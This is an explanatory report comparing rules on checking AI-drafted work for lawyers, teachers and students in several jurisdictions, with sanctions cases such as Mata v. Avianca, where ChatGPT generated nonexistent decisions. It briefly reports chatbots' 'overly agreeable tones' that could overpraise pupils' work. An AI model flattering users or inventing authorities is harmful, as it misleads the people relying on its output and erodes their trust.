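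Holland & Knight takes a broader view in its alert, writing that reasonable verification "may require" confirming that the authority exists, remains good law and supports the proposition. That interpretation is sensible, but it remains an inference until a court decides. The history of the phrase gives it some support, because the quotations in *Noland* were false and checking that the cited cases existed would not have exposed them. But a lawyer facing sanctions could argue that the legislature considered a duty to read and removed it. The legislature may simply have thought "read" redundant, or may have wanted to spare lawyers from reading a long decision in full for one point.

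The general duty to verify "outputs" is a better basis for covering overstatement, because the exaggerated sentence is an inaccurate output. But the duty requires only reasonable steps, and a lawyer could argue that looking up every case met that standard.

The January draft of the bill addressed misdescribed sources in its rule for arbitrators, the private decision-makers who settle disputes outside court. If an AI tool could not cite sources open to independent verification, an arbitrator could not assume that the sources "exist or are characterized accurately". This was the only wording in the bill that distinguished a source's existence from its accurate description. The enacted version omits the clause about characterisation but still bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to AI.

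### Telling the court about AI

A disclosure rule requires a lawyer to tell the court that AI helped with a document, while a certification rule requires a signed statement that someone has checked it. Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Dallas, issued one of the first certification orders in 2023, soon after the events in *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers had to certify either that they had not used generative AI for a filing or that a human had checked any AI-drafted text for accuracy against print reporters or traditional legal databases.

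As enacted, California's SB 574 requires lawyers to disclose the use of generative AI "for all documents submitted to the court". Under the January draft, lawyers were only expected to consider disclosing AI use in content for the public. The duty to tell the court first appeared in the 2 July version. California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) described this duty when the bill went to the governor, but the official digest printed with the law and Carolino's list of the main requirements both omit it, so a lawyer who relied on either could easily miss it.

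The statute doesn't specify where the disclosure should appear or how much AI use triggers it. Read literally, it would require a lawyer who asked a chatbot to shorten one heading to tell the judge. Disclosure can help catch subtle distortions only indirectly, by prompting a judge or opponent to check the cited decisions. That benefit will shrink as more lawyers use AI, because a disclosure on nearly every brief won't help a busy judge choose which ones to check.

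### The State Bar's proposed comments

While the legislature worked on SB 574, the State Bar of California was drafting its own changes. In a letter dated 22 August 2025, the state Supreme Court had directed the bar to consider moving parts of its practical guidance on AI into the conduct rules and to address agentic AI. The bar's ethics committee responded with new comments, the explanatory notes printed beneath a rule. Under California's Rule 1.0, comments guide interpretation but are not themselves a basis for discipline.

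The most important proposal concerns Rule 3.3, on candor. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises it as requiring lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate before submitting them to a court, including that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The duty applies to all authorities, including any that came from AI.

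"Misstated" covers a holding that the draft gets wrong. "Taken out of context" describes many overstatements well, such as a ruling about one negligent landlord presented without the facts that limited it. It also covers some omissions, but only those within the cited decision. If the draft omits a separate, later ruling, the authority it cites may still be in context.

The committee's explanation for the proposals refers to "outdated, incomplete, or non-existent" authorities in court documents, so its concern goes beyond fake cases. A lawyer who checks only that an authority exists will not catch one that is outdated.

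LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes the State Bar of California's March proposal for Rule 1.1, on competence, which required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" regarding any AI output. The first public comment period ended on 4 May 2026. In June, after reading the public's responses, the committee changed several proposals but left the comment to Rule 3.3 unchanged.

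| Subject | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (Rule 1.1) | Review and verify any output | Exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of use; verify authorities cited to clients and other parties |
| Telling clients (Rule 1.4) | Required if AI use presents a significant risk or materially affects the representation | Evaluate the duty to tell clients in light of the circumstances |
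| Confidentiality (Rule 1.6) | Exposing information to AI counts as revealing it if there is a "material risk" of misuse | The same, but for a "substantial risk" |
| Candor (Rule 3.3) | No authority fabricated, misstated or taken out of context | Unchanged |

Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) describes the new competence wording as broader. It now covers what a lawyer types into the tool as well as what comes out, but it is also less demanding, because exercising judgment about a summary is a vaguer task than verifying it. The most useful addition is the duty to verify authorities cited to clients and other parties. A lawyer would have to check the "accuracy and existence" of the cases in an advice letter, even though no judge will see the letter.

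### What the critics wanted

Jonathan Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer writing in a personal capacity, sent the committee the most detailed objection discussed here. In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Morris (2026) supports the project but argues that "all aspects" is unworkable. Read literally, the phrase could require a lawyer to reconstruct computing steps that nobody can inspect. Lawyers who reacted by reviewing only the final document could miss an earlier step in which an AI agent chose some sources and ignored others.

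Morris would limit the duty to "material aspects" and let the amount of review vary with the task, the system's independence and the consequences of a mistake. This resembles the sliding scale in Opinion 512 and has the same weakness. A lawyer has to judge what is material before knowing where the errors are, and a change from "may" to "will" looks trivial until somebody relies on it. But an "all aspects" duty gives a discipline office no way to tell a serious lapse from a harmless one, and lawyers tend to ignore a duty that nobody could fully perform.

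Morris also argues that hallucinations are only the visible part of the problem. An AI system might leave out a decisive record, or produce a reasonable-looking answer that rests on assumptions the lawyer never notices. A draft with either flaw could still be true in every sentence. None of the proposed comments directly addresses these flaws, although judgment over "all aspects" could include asking what the system left out.

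Morris wanted a clear standard for when lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI. The standard proposed in the comment is almost word for word the same as the one the committee removed in June. Morris warned that without it, some lawyers will disclose every routine use and others will disclose nothing.

In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens criticizes the drafts for neglecting systems that act with little supervision. Stephens works for a company that sells technology to lawyers, but Morris, who has no product to sell, made much the same point in August.

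The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the proposals as open for another round of feedback until 12 January 2027, so the June wording may change again. The bar's board must then consider them, and the state Supreme Court must adopt any final version. SB 574, which has looser wording on citations, will therefore take effect while the comment that would best explain how to check an authority is still a draft.

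### New York, Texas and Florida

Part 161 of New York's court rules, in effect since June 2026, targets "fabricated or fictitious" material. An invented case is plainly both, and an invented quotation from a real case is fabricated too. Misstated holdings are harder to classify. A judge might accept that a holding the court never made is "fictitious," especially if the brief reversed the outcome. But an overstated conclusion has some support in its source, and calling it fictitious would greatly stretch the word's meaning. For those errors, New York lawyers must look to the general conduct rules and the New York State Bar Association's advisory guideline on verification.

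A proposal in Texas is more precise. It addresses citations, quotations and holdings, which correspond closely to fabricated authority, false quotation and misstated authority. A lawyer following it would have to check what the court decided as well as whether the case exists. It probably covers overstatement too, since "landlords are liable" poorly describes a holding about one landlord. It does not cover the omission of the later ruling that refused to extend liability, because the draft contains no citation, quotation or holding from that ruling to check.

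Florida's requirement that authorities "exist and are accurately cited" falls somewhere between the two, because "accurately cited" can mean either that the name, court, volume and page are correct or that the case supports the point it is cited for. "Exist" already covers invented cases, so "accurately cited" must add something, but the first meaning adds enough. A Florida judge who wanted to punish a misstated holding could adopt the second, though a lawyer could fairly complain that the rule gave little warning of it.

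### Two courts abroad

A practice note on generative AI has been in force in the Supreme Court of New South Wales, Australia, since February 2025. If a lawyer used generative AI to prepare written submissions, the author must verify in the submissions that the authorities cited exist, are accurate and are relevant to the proceedings. The relevance requirement helps catch genuine cases that have nothing to do with the dispute.

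The note also forbids lawyers to rely solely on a generative AI tool for this verification. The models' mistakes in Kaliutau's experiment suggest the restriction is wise. Lawyers may still use a second model for a first pass before checking the sources themselves.

Ontario's civil courts took a narrower approach. Since December 2024, a lawyer filing a factum, the written argument in a Canadian case, has had to include a signed statement about the "authenticity" of every authority it lists. The requirement applies whether or not anyone used AI, which avoids arguments over what counts as AI use. But the statement can be true even if the factum badly misdescribes an authentic decision.

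### Are special rules worth having?

The Fifth Circuit considered a special rule on generative AI before most other courts did. In November 2023 it proposed requiring everyone who filed documents with the court to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed the generated text for accuracy, including its citations and legal analysis. The court received 13 comments and declined to adopt the rule in June 2024. It reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and that using AI would not excuse a breach of that duty.

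That certificate would have covered more than many of the rules other courts later adopted, because "legal analysis" includes what a brief says about a case. The certificate was rejected, but in *Fletcher v. Experian* the same court used powers it already had to punish false quotations and misrepresented decisions.

The best argument against special rules is that general duties of accuracy already cover every level of error in a court filing, whatever produced it. A special rule also has to define AI, and that definition may become outdated as AI becomes part of ordinary word processors and legal databases. When individual judges issue separate orders, lawyers who work in several courts must keep track of different certificates. A lawyer who reads a narrow rule against "fabricated or fictitious" material may also stop checking after confirming that every case is real.

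Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* notes that California's lawmakers could build on lawyers' existing professional duties. Farella Braun + Martel expects SB 574 to do little to deter lawyers from using AI, but calls it an important reminder to verify what they rely on.

New rules are worth the trouble because they can settle questions that general duties leave open. As reminders alone they would add little, given how much publicity the fake cases have already had. SB 574 requires an attorney responsible for the filing to do the checking personally. New South Wales doesn't allow a lawyer to leave the checking to a second AI tool. The California comment would establish that a citation taken out of context is a matter of candor, even when the case is genuine. A national standard could reduce some of the variation between courts, and the New York City Bar committee whose policy paper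 Law360 reported wants one in the Model Rules.

A special rule is therefore easiest to justify when it spells out a check that lawyers might otherwise skip. By that standard, the Texas proposal and the California comment on candor add the most. A rule that only requires lawyers to check that cited cases exist adds much less, since they already know they may not cite invented ones.

In the table below, "stated" means that the text explicitly covers the error. "Inferred" means that a court would have to interpret a broader word, such as "accurate", to cover it, and "unlikely" means that the wording gives little basis for doing so. The table uses the June 2026 version of the California comment. None of the texts explicitly covers overstatement or misleading omission.

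| Text and status | Fabricated authority | False quotation | Misstated authority | Overstated conclusion | Misleading omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 574, duty to verify output (from January 2027) | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Unlikely |
| SB 574, ban on unverified citations (from January 2027) | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Unlikely |
| California comment on Rule 3.3 (proposed) | Stated | Inferred | Stated | Inferred | Inferred, within the cited decision |
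| New York Part 161 (in force) | Stated | Inferred | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Texas proposal | Stated | Stated | Stated | Inferred | Unlikely |
| Florida rule | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Unlikely |
| New South Wales practice note (in force) | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Unlikely |
| Ontario certificate (in force) | Stated | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
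| Fifth Circuit certificate (rejected) | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |

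## Policies and codes for educators and students

Courts wrote their AI rules after lawyers had cited invented cases in filings. Schools and universities wrote many of theirs because students were handing in work written by AI, so these policies tend to cover students' use of AI in more detail than teachers' use of it, such as generating comments on essays. The same document often covers both uses, but student work mainly needs to be checked for authorship, while AI text used by educators, like that used by lawyers, mainly needs to be checked for accuracy.

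Suppose a teacher uses AI to write comments on a pupil's essay, an explanation of its mark, and a handout about a study of phones in classrooms. The comments praise the pupil's "thorough" use of sources, but the essay uses only two. The explanation says the essay ignores the opposing view, but the whole fourth paragraph is about that view. The handout says phones lower grades, but the study found only a correlation at one school. The comments and the handout overstate their conclusions, while the explanation misstates what the essay contains. Checking that the essay and the study exist would not catch any of these errors.

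### Teachers' codes

For American educators, the closest equivalent to the Model Rules is NASDTEC's *Model Code of Ethics for Educators* (2023). NASDTEC is an association of the state bodies that license and discipline educators. The code never mentions AI, but its definition of technology as "current and future tools" is broad enough to include AI.

One standard requires educators to use "data, data sources, or findings accurately, reliably and ethically". That covers the phone handout, because a teacher who presents a correlation found at one school as a general rule is not using the finding accurately. This standard is broader than most court rules on AI, which mainly concern citations. Another standard, on evaluating electronic information for reliability and bias, comes closest to a duty to verify. A third limits assessments to the purposes for which they have been validated, so a teacher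 who marks essays with an untested chatbot may breach the code even if the marks are fair.

The code is less clear about inflated feedback. Under the code, educators should share educational records "objectively", but a comment in the margin of an essay may not be a record. Its standard on accuracy and honesty in communications applies when an educator represents the school in the community, so it does not cover a private comment to a pupil.

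The model code binds nobody until a state or an employer adopts it. A page for Arkansas educators, *Mission, History and Rationale*, notes that the model code does not replace the state's own. Binding codes can be much narrower. St. Olaf College's *The Minnesota Code of Ethics for Teachers* sets that state's code beside the model code. Minnesota forbids teachers to deliberately suppress or distort subject matter, or to knowingly make false statements about students. A teacher who unknowingly passes on an AI's exaggeration has done neither. Rule 3.3 for lawyers has a similar gap because it also requires knowledge, but lawyers' duty of competence covers careless mistakes. The Minnesota code also lets teachers delegate teaching responsibilities only to licensed staff. Read literally, that would bar a teacher from handing a lesson over to software, though the rule was surely written with people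 in mind.

### England's guidance for teachers

England's Department for Education has been fairly consistent about who is responsible for AI-drafted work. The October 2023 text of its *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023) made the final document the professional responsibility of the person who produced it and their organisation. The department's *AI in schools and colleges* (2025) lets teachers use AI for planning, marking and feedback if they check that the output is accurate and appropriate, and again makes both the teacher and the school responsible.

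The Department for Education's May 2026 training materials, *The safe and effective use of AI in education*, give the most detailed advice on checking. Someone with subject expertise must always check the output, and staff should compare its claims with trusted sources such as curriculum documents and exam board specifications. The materials warn of sources that do not exist, outdated evidence and plausible information that fails under scrutiny. They also ask teachers to make sure AI-written mark schemes are "accurate and complete", one of the few explicit references to omission in these texts.

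Subject expertise is a good check on lesson materials, but it has limits. A biology teacher will notice a mistake about photosynthesis, but may have to open the study to see that the phone handout overstates it. To check feedback on a history essay, even an expert teacher has to read the essay, which uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. The training materials partly reflect this, stating that marking helps teachers understand their students and that decisions about feedback must stay with the teacher. Their safety module adds that staff must check and adapt AI feedback on students' work. The Department for Education also warns there that chatbots can have "overly agreeable tones", which makes it harder for users to stay objective. An overly agreeable model could easily overpraise a pupil's work too.

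For high-stakes work, the materials rule out using AI to make summative judgements (final assessments of what a student has achieved) or to predict attainment. They are less clear about references and reports to outsiders. Teachers "should be careful" when using AI to write these "without thorough review and adaptation". This is presumably meant to require a thorough review, but it could also be read as allowing teachers to send an unreviewed reference if they are careful. The same wording would cover a misconduct report to an exam board.

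All of this is guidance, but a school can make it binding on staff through its own policy. The Teaching Regulation Agency, which can ban teachers from the profession in England, deals only with serious misconduct, so any action over a careless AI-generated comment would come from the employer.

The guidance is still changing. Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) reports that a consultancy will write national standards for teachers' use of AI. In September, a parliamentary committee heard that school leaders were struggling to keep up, according to Tes' *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance* (2026). In November, a minister answering a question about potential harm went much further than the published guidance and said that schools should not use AI chatbots (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026).

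### Who may decide the mark

The rules on marking are stricter. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, told exam boards in September 2023 that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explained that its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and that it wanted to keep bias, inaccuracy and unexplained marks out of a system that issues about 11 million certificates a year. Software that follows a fixed marking scheme set by human experts does not count as AI for this purpose. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but kept the same approach, according to *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children.

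The ban on AI as the sole marker depends on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, applies the ban to work that schools and colleges mark themselves as well as to exams marked by the board.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Assessments*, published by the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards in the UK, sets rules for teachers and assessors. The 2025 edition allows teachers to use AI to help them mark, but they must still read the whole piece of work, decide for themselves what mark it deserves and take responsibility for that mark. This largely prevents a teacher from approving the software's mark at a glance and arguing that the software was not the "sole" marker.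 The duty is stricter than the sliding scale in the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, which lets a lawyer leave most of a set of contracts unread. The JCQ duty covers only marks that count towards a qualification, so it does not apply to feedback on ordinary homework.

In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), Handford and Williamson point out that students have a right to challenge a mark, but that an AI's explanation for it may be "unreliable, unavailable, or difficult to interpret". Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

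The ban on AI as sole marker does not fully solve that problem. A teacher can read an essay, settle on a fair mark and then ask an AI to write the justification. This complies with the ban because a person decided the mark, but the justification may describe faults that the essay doesn't have. A student who appeals would then be arguing against reasons that nobody used to decide the mark.

Human markers also make mistakes, and Ofqual accepts that AI could help to check their work and train new markers. Bauckham has said that AI can cut costs and increase accuracy in the qualifications system. But in a speech reported in FE Week's *More scrutiny of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, Bauckham described AI as "not actually as good as you might think" at marking.

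### Advice from other governments

The United States has no national equivalent of Ofqual. In July 2025, the U.S. Department of Education sent its grant recipients a letter confirming that they may spend grant money on AI if they follow each programme's existing rules. Dowd, in *Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds to Improve Education Outcomes*, lists the letter's five principles: AI should be educator-led, ethical, accessible, transparent and explainable, and protective of data. Accuracy is not on the list, though "educator-led" implies that a person stays in charge. The letter covers how grant holders spend federal money, so an inflated comment on an essay would be very unlikely to put a grant at risk.

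UNESCO's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* (2023) advises governments and institutions to keep people in control of AI and to check tools before adopting them. The guidance is not binding, and teachers are not accountable to UNESCO for mistakes.

School systems can be more direct with their own staff. In Victoria, Australia, the Department of Education's *Generative artificial intelligence* requires schools to tell staff not to use generative AI to communicate with students and parents in ways that replace teachers' "unique voice and professional judgement". The rule protects teachers' judgement, which helps accuracy only when that judgement is good. A teacher who sent AI feedback to a pupil without reading it would probably break the rule even if the feedback was accurate, while a teacher who read the feedback, agreed with it and missed an exaggeration probably would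 not.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates AI marking under product rules. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III. The list covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning. It also covers systems for deciding admissions, judging what level of education a person should receive and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The last category clearly includes exam-monitoring software. It is less clear whether it includes an AI detector that a teacher runs on homework, because homework is not obviously a test.

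Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Under Article 26, a school that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is the closest counterpart in education to a lawyer's duty of supervision. It is more demanding in one respect, because it explicitly addresses over-trust in machines, whereas the lawyers' supervision rules were written with human assistants in mind.

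The Act's accuracy requirement applies to the system as a whole, so a marking tool could meet its declared level of accuracy and still misdescribe one pupil's essay. That pupil's best protection is Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of those decisions' main elements. The explanation could expose an unsupported reason for a failing grade in a final exam, but a comment on homework is unlikely to be covered.

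Ordinary chatbots are hard to classify because the classification depends on a system's intended use, and they are not sold as marking tools. If a school adopts one for marking anyway, Article 25 can give the school the much heavier duties of a developer. Exemptions also cover narrow or preparatory tasks and improvements to work that a person has already finished. Software that only tidies a teacher's own comments may therefore escape the high-risk rules, even though it could change "some use of sources" to "thorough use of sources".

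These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The Commission finished its *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026) for educators in November 2025, before that agreement, so schools should take the date from the amended Act.

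### What students may do

Student policies differ most over whether students may use AI. The Department for Education leaves the decision to each school or college in England. At Basingstoke College of Technology, which features in the department's training materials, students agree to an AI policy when they enrol and take a module on acceptable use in their first week. Since 2025 the University of Sydney has separated supervised "secure" assessments, which can exclude AI, from "open" ones, in which students may generally use AI if they acknowledge it. JCQ's rules are stricter because they protect national qualifications. Students must submit their own work, acknowledge any use of AI and, under the 2025 edition, keep a copy of their prompts and the output.

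Most policies specify what is permitted in more detail than how misconduct must be proved. In England and Wales, the student complaints ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, expects universities to prove misconduct, normally on the balance of probabilities. The exam boards use the same standard in malpractice cases. But before a school submits coursework, it must confirm that the work is the student's own, and a teacher who isn't satisfied can refuse. At that stage, the burden of proof in practice falls partly on the student, who may need to produce notes or drafts, or explain the essay in person.

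Policymakers have become more sceptical of AI detectors. The University of Cape Town stopped using Turnitin's AI score in October 2025, and Curtin University in Australia switched off the same feature from January 2026. JCQ still allows detectors as one part of a wider review of the evidence. The Department for Education's training materials describe them as unreliable and more likely to harm some groups, such as students who speak English as an additional language. The materials recommend that teachers rely on their knowledge of a student's usual work and talk to the student. That seems fairer than relying on a score, but a teacher's impression that an essay "doesn't sound like" a pupil can also be wrong, and the pupil will find that impression even harder to rebut than a score.

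In April 2026, Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advised exam boards on what "all reasonable steps" against students' misuse of AI might involve. Ofqual followed this in November with its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026).

### When a student cites a real source wrongly

Suppose a student asks an AI about the phone study, declares the AI use, and writes that the study "proves" phones lower grades. The study is real and the reference is correct. Most academic integrity policies would treat this as poor scholarship, and the student would only lose marks. If the student had hidden the use of AI, that concealment could be misconduct, and it would be just as serious if the summary were accurate.

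JCQ's 2025 edition comes closest to a duty to verify. If an AI tool names its sources, students must check them and reference them in the usual way. If it doesn't, students should verify the content independently. When a tool exaggerates the finding of a real study, a student who opened the study would probably notice, but one who only confirmed that it existed could claim to have checked the source. California's phrase "personally verified" has the same ambiguity. JCQ also lists references that can't be found as a possible sign of AI misuse, so an invented study may start an investigation, while an exaggerated finding from a real study looks like normal student work.

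The table below uses the same labels as the table for court rules. A false quotation here could be a sentence the AI attributes to a pupil who never wrote it.

| Text | Fabricated authority | False quotation | Misstated authority | Overstated conclusion | Misleading omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDTEC model code | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Department for Education training materials | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Stated, for mark schemes only |
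| Ofqual and JCQ rules on marking | Unlikely | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| US Department of Education letter | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Victoria's school policy | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| JCQ rules for students (2025 edition) | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Unlikely |

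The marking rules are unusual because they catch subtler errors better than they catch fabrication. They require a person to read the student's work, which exposes cases where the AI has misdescribed it, but they do not require anyone to look up the sources mentioned in the AI's feedback.

### How this compares with law

| | Lawyers in the US | Educators | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Partners, managers and direct supervisors, under Rules 5.1 and 5.3 | The employer; under the EU AI Act, a trained overseer for high-risk systems | The teacher or assessor |
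| Duty to verify | In ethics opinions and some court rules | In guidance and some exam rules; implied in the model code | In JCQ's rules; otherwise mostly a matter of marks |
| Who can complain | Clients, opponents and judges | Students, parents, colleagues and employers | The instructor or the exam board |
| Likely penalty | Sanction, discipline or damages | Correction, retraining or a warning; dismissal or loss of licence in serious cases | Lower marks, disqualification or expulsion |

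The rules for lawyers and educators differ most in the supervisor's role. A managing partner can face discipline under Rule 5.1 for poor supervision, but a head teacher has no equivalent personal duty in the model code. The Department for Education's *Leadership Toolkit Transcript* lists tool safety, data protection and staff training as matters for school leaders to consider, but it is a planning aid and carries no penalty.

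Within education, the rules are also stricter for students than for teachers. A student who fails to acknowledge AI help with work for a qualification can be disqualified, even if everything in the work is accurate, while a teacher who sends out inaccurate AI feedback usually faces no formal penalty. This difference is partly justified, because a qualification certifies what the student can do unaided, and nobody expects a teacher to write every worksheet from scratch. But it gives teachers less incentive to check AI output than their students have.

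Complaints will not make up for that, because pupils have reason to dispute only the errors that hurt them. A pupil who loses marks for ignoring the opposing view can point to the fourth paragraph, where the essay discusses it, but one wrongly praised for thoroughness after using two sources may not learn of the mistake until a human examiner marks the next essay.

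## Sanctions for invented authorities and who received them

American courts have penalised lawyers for citing cases invented by AI since 2023. The penalties began at a few thousand dollars and now include six-figure sums, lost lawsuits and suspension from practice, although the heaviest were usually for other misconduct as well. An opponent in a lawsuit has a reason to look for mistakes in a brief and can report them to the judge, whereas a pupil may never learn that a teacher's comment was wrong.

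### How much fault a court must find

The fault required depends on which power the court uses. Under Rule 11, a lawyer must believe, after reasonable inquiry, that a filing's legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The duty continues if the lawyer later argues from the filing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel (2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*) explains that carelessness is enough if the opponent asks for sanctions and the 21 days for correction have passed. If the judge starts the process, the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in New York, requires subjective bad faith. A lawyer acts in bad faith by knowingly making a false statement, or by suspecting that it is false and deliberately not checking. Not all other federal appeals courts require bad faith when the judge starts the process.

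Appeals courts can also use Rule 38 of the appellate rules to award damages and up to double costs against someone who brings a frivolous appeal. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, wrote for the Sixth Circuit that the lawyer need not have intended the appeal to be frivolous. An appeal with some merit can become frivolous because of how a lawyer argues it, for instance by inventing cases or substantially misrepresenting the law. Rule 38 covers only costs and fees, so the Sixth Circuit imposed fines under its inherent power, which required bad faith or something equivalent.

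These standards fit invented cases much better than overstatements. A fake decision can never count as existing law, but Castel quotes an earlier ruling that "merely incorrect legal statements" do not justify sanctions under the part of Rule 11 that covers legal arguments. A lawyer who overstated a narrower decision by writing that "landlords are liable when they ignore a written complaint" could defend the sentence as a mistake, or as an argument for extending that decision, which Rule 11 allows.

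### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague of more than 25 years, Peter LoDuca, signed the filings while Schwartz did the work.

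Schwartz's firm had a research service with limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. He first told it to "argue that" the bankruptcy extended the deadline. He later asked for supporting case law, "specific holdings" and "more cases", and ChatGPT generated excerpts from decisions that did not exist. Schwartz could not find the full text of one of them, *Varghese*, but still relied on it in court.

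LoDuca checked the brief for style and grammar and signed it on 1 March without reading any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they could find did not support the points they were cited for. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it.

In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming to be on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. LoDuca then signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, attaching excerpts of the fake decisions. In one of them, *Varghese*, a claim over one man's death changed without explanation into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel thought that anyone who read the opening passages would have noticed.

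Schwartz first admitted the problem on 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. Schwartz said that he had used ChatGPT only to supplement other research, but conceded at the hearing that he had done almost none. Neither lawyer withdrew the brief.

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single penalty of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to the six judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Because Castel had raised the issue of sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith, and most of the evidence for it came from what the lawyers did after Avianca's challenge. If they had admitted what they had done after Avianca's reply or the April orders, Castel wrote, the record would "look quite different". The penalty was low because Rule 11 limits a sanction to what deterrence requires. The lawyers had clean records,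 had expressed remorse and had already suffered much publicity. The firm had arranged its own training, and Avianca had not asked for its legal fees.

Castel also found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry, whereas sloppy research would only have been unreasonable. That distinction could protect a lawyer who looks up every case name but reads none of the decisions. Because that lawyer has made some inquiry, a New York federal judge acting on their own initiative might struggle to penalise an overstated holding in the brief. The brief in *Mata* also cited several real decisions, and Castel noted in a footnote that only one of them fully supported the point it was cited for.

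### Larger penalties and what they punished

The *Whiting* appeals arose from lawsuits over a city fireworks show in Tennessee. The Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in the briefs and ordered the two lawyers to supply copies of the cases they had cited and say whether they had used AI. They replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it. In March 2026 the court fined each of them $15,000 and ordered them to pay double costs and the other side's legal fees for all three appeals. Judge Bush explained that the misconduct had affected three cases and that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate".

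Much of that severity was a response to conduct unrelated to AI. Courts had previously disciplined both lawyers for lack of candor, and the lawyers were appealing earlier sanctions when they filed these briefs. They had also defied the court's order and accused the court of harassment. As LawSites points out, the court never found that AI had produced the citations. *Whiting* therefore applies to invented citations from any source, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to an otherwise honest lawyer who trusted a chatbot. The decision also made AI use harder to conceal because, as the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog (2026) notes, the court held that lawyers cannot cite client confidentiality to avoid questions about whether they used AI and how they checked their citations.

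The largest of these penalties came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family's dispute over a winery. *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), by the legal data seller Vaquill AI, describes three briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed made-up quotations to eight real sources. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke fined the lead lawyer $15,500 in December 2025 and awarded the opponents $94,704.38 in legal fees the following March. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) gives a total of $109,700, but the two orders add up to $110,204.38. Clarke also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. They had sought $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, so the dismissal may have cost them far more than the lawyers paid.

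The size of the fine was based on the 15 cases and eight quotations. The lawyers' later conduct helps explain the dismissal. Four weeks after the opponents pointed out the first two fake cases, the plaintiffs filed a brief citing six more. The lead lawyer then filed amended briefs that removed the fake cases and quotations but kept the statements of law they supposedly supported. In one place, he removed only the quotation marks and left the invented passage. Clarke called this an attempted cover-up. The edits also made the errors harder to find, because a text search can expose a false quotation but not an unsupported assertion. The lead lawyer has since told the court that he never used AI, and the plaintiffs have appealed.

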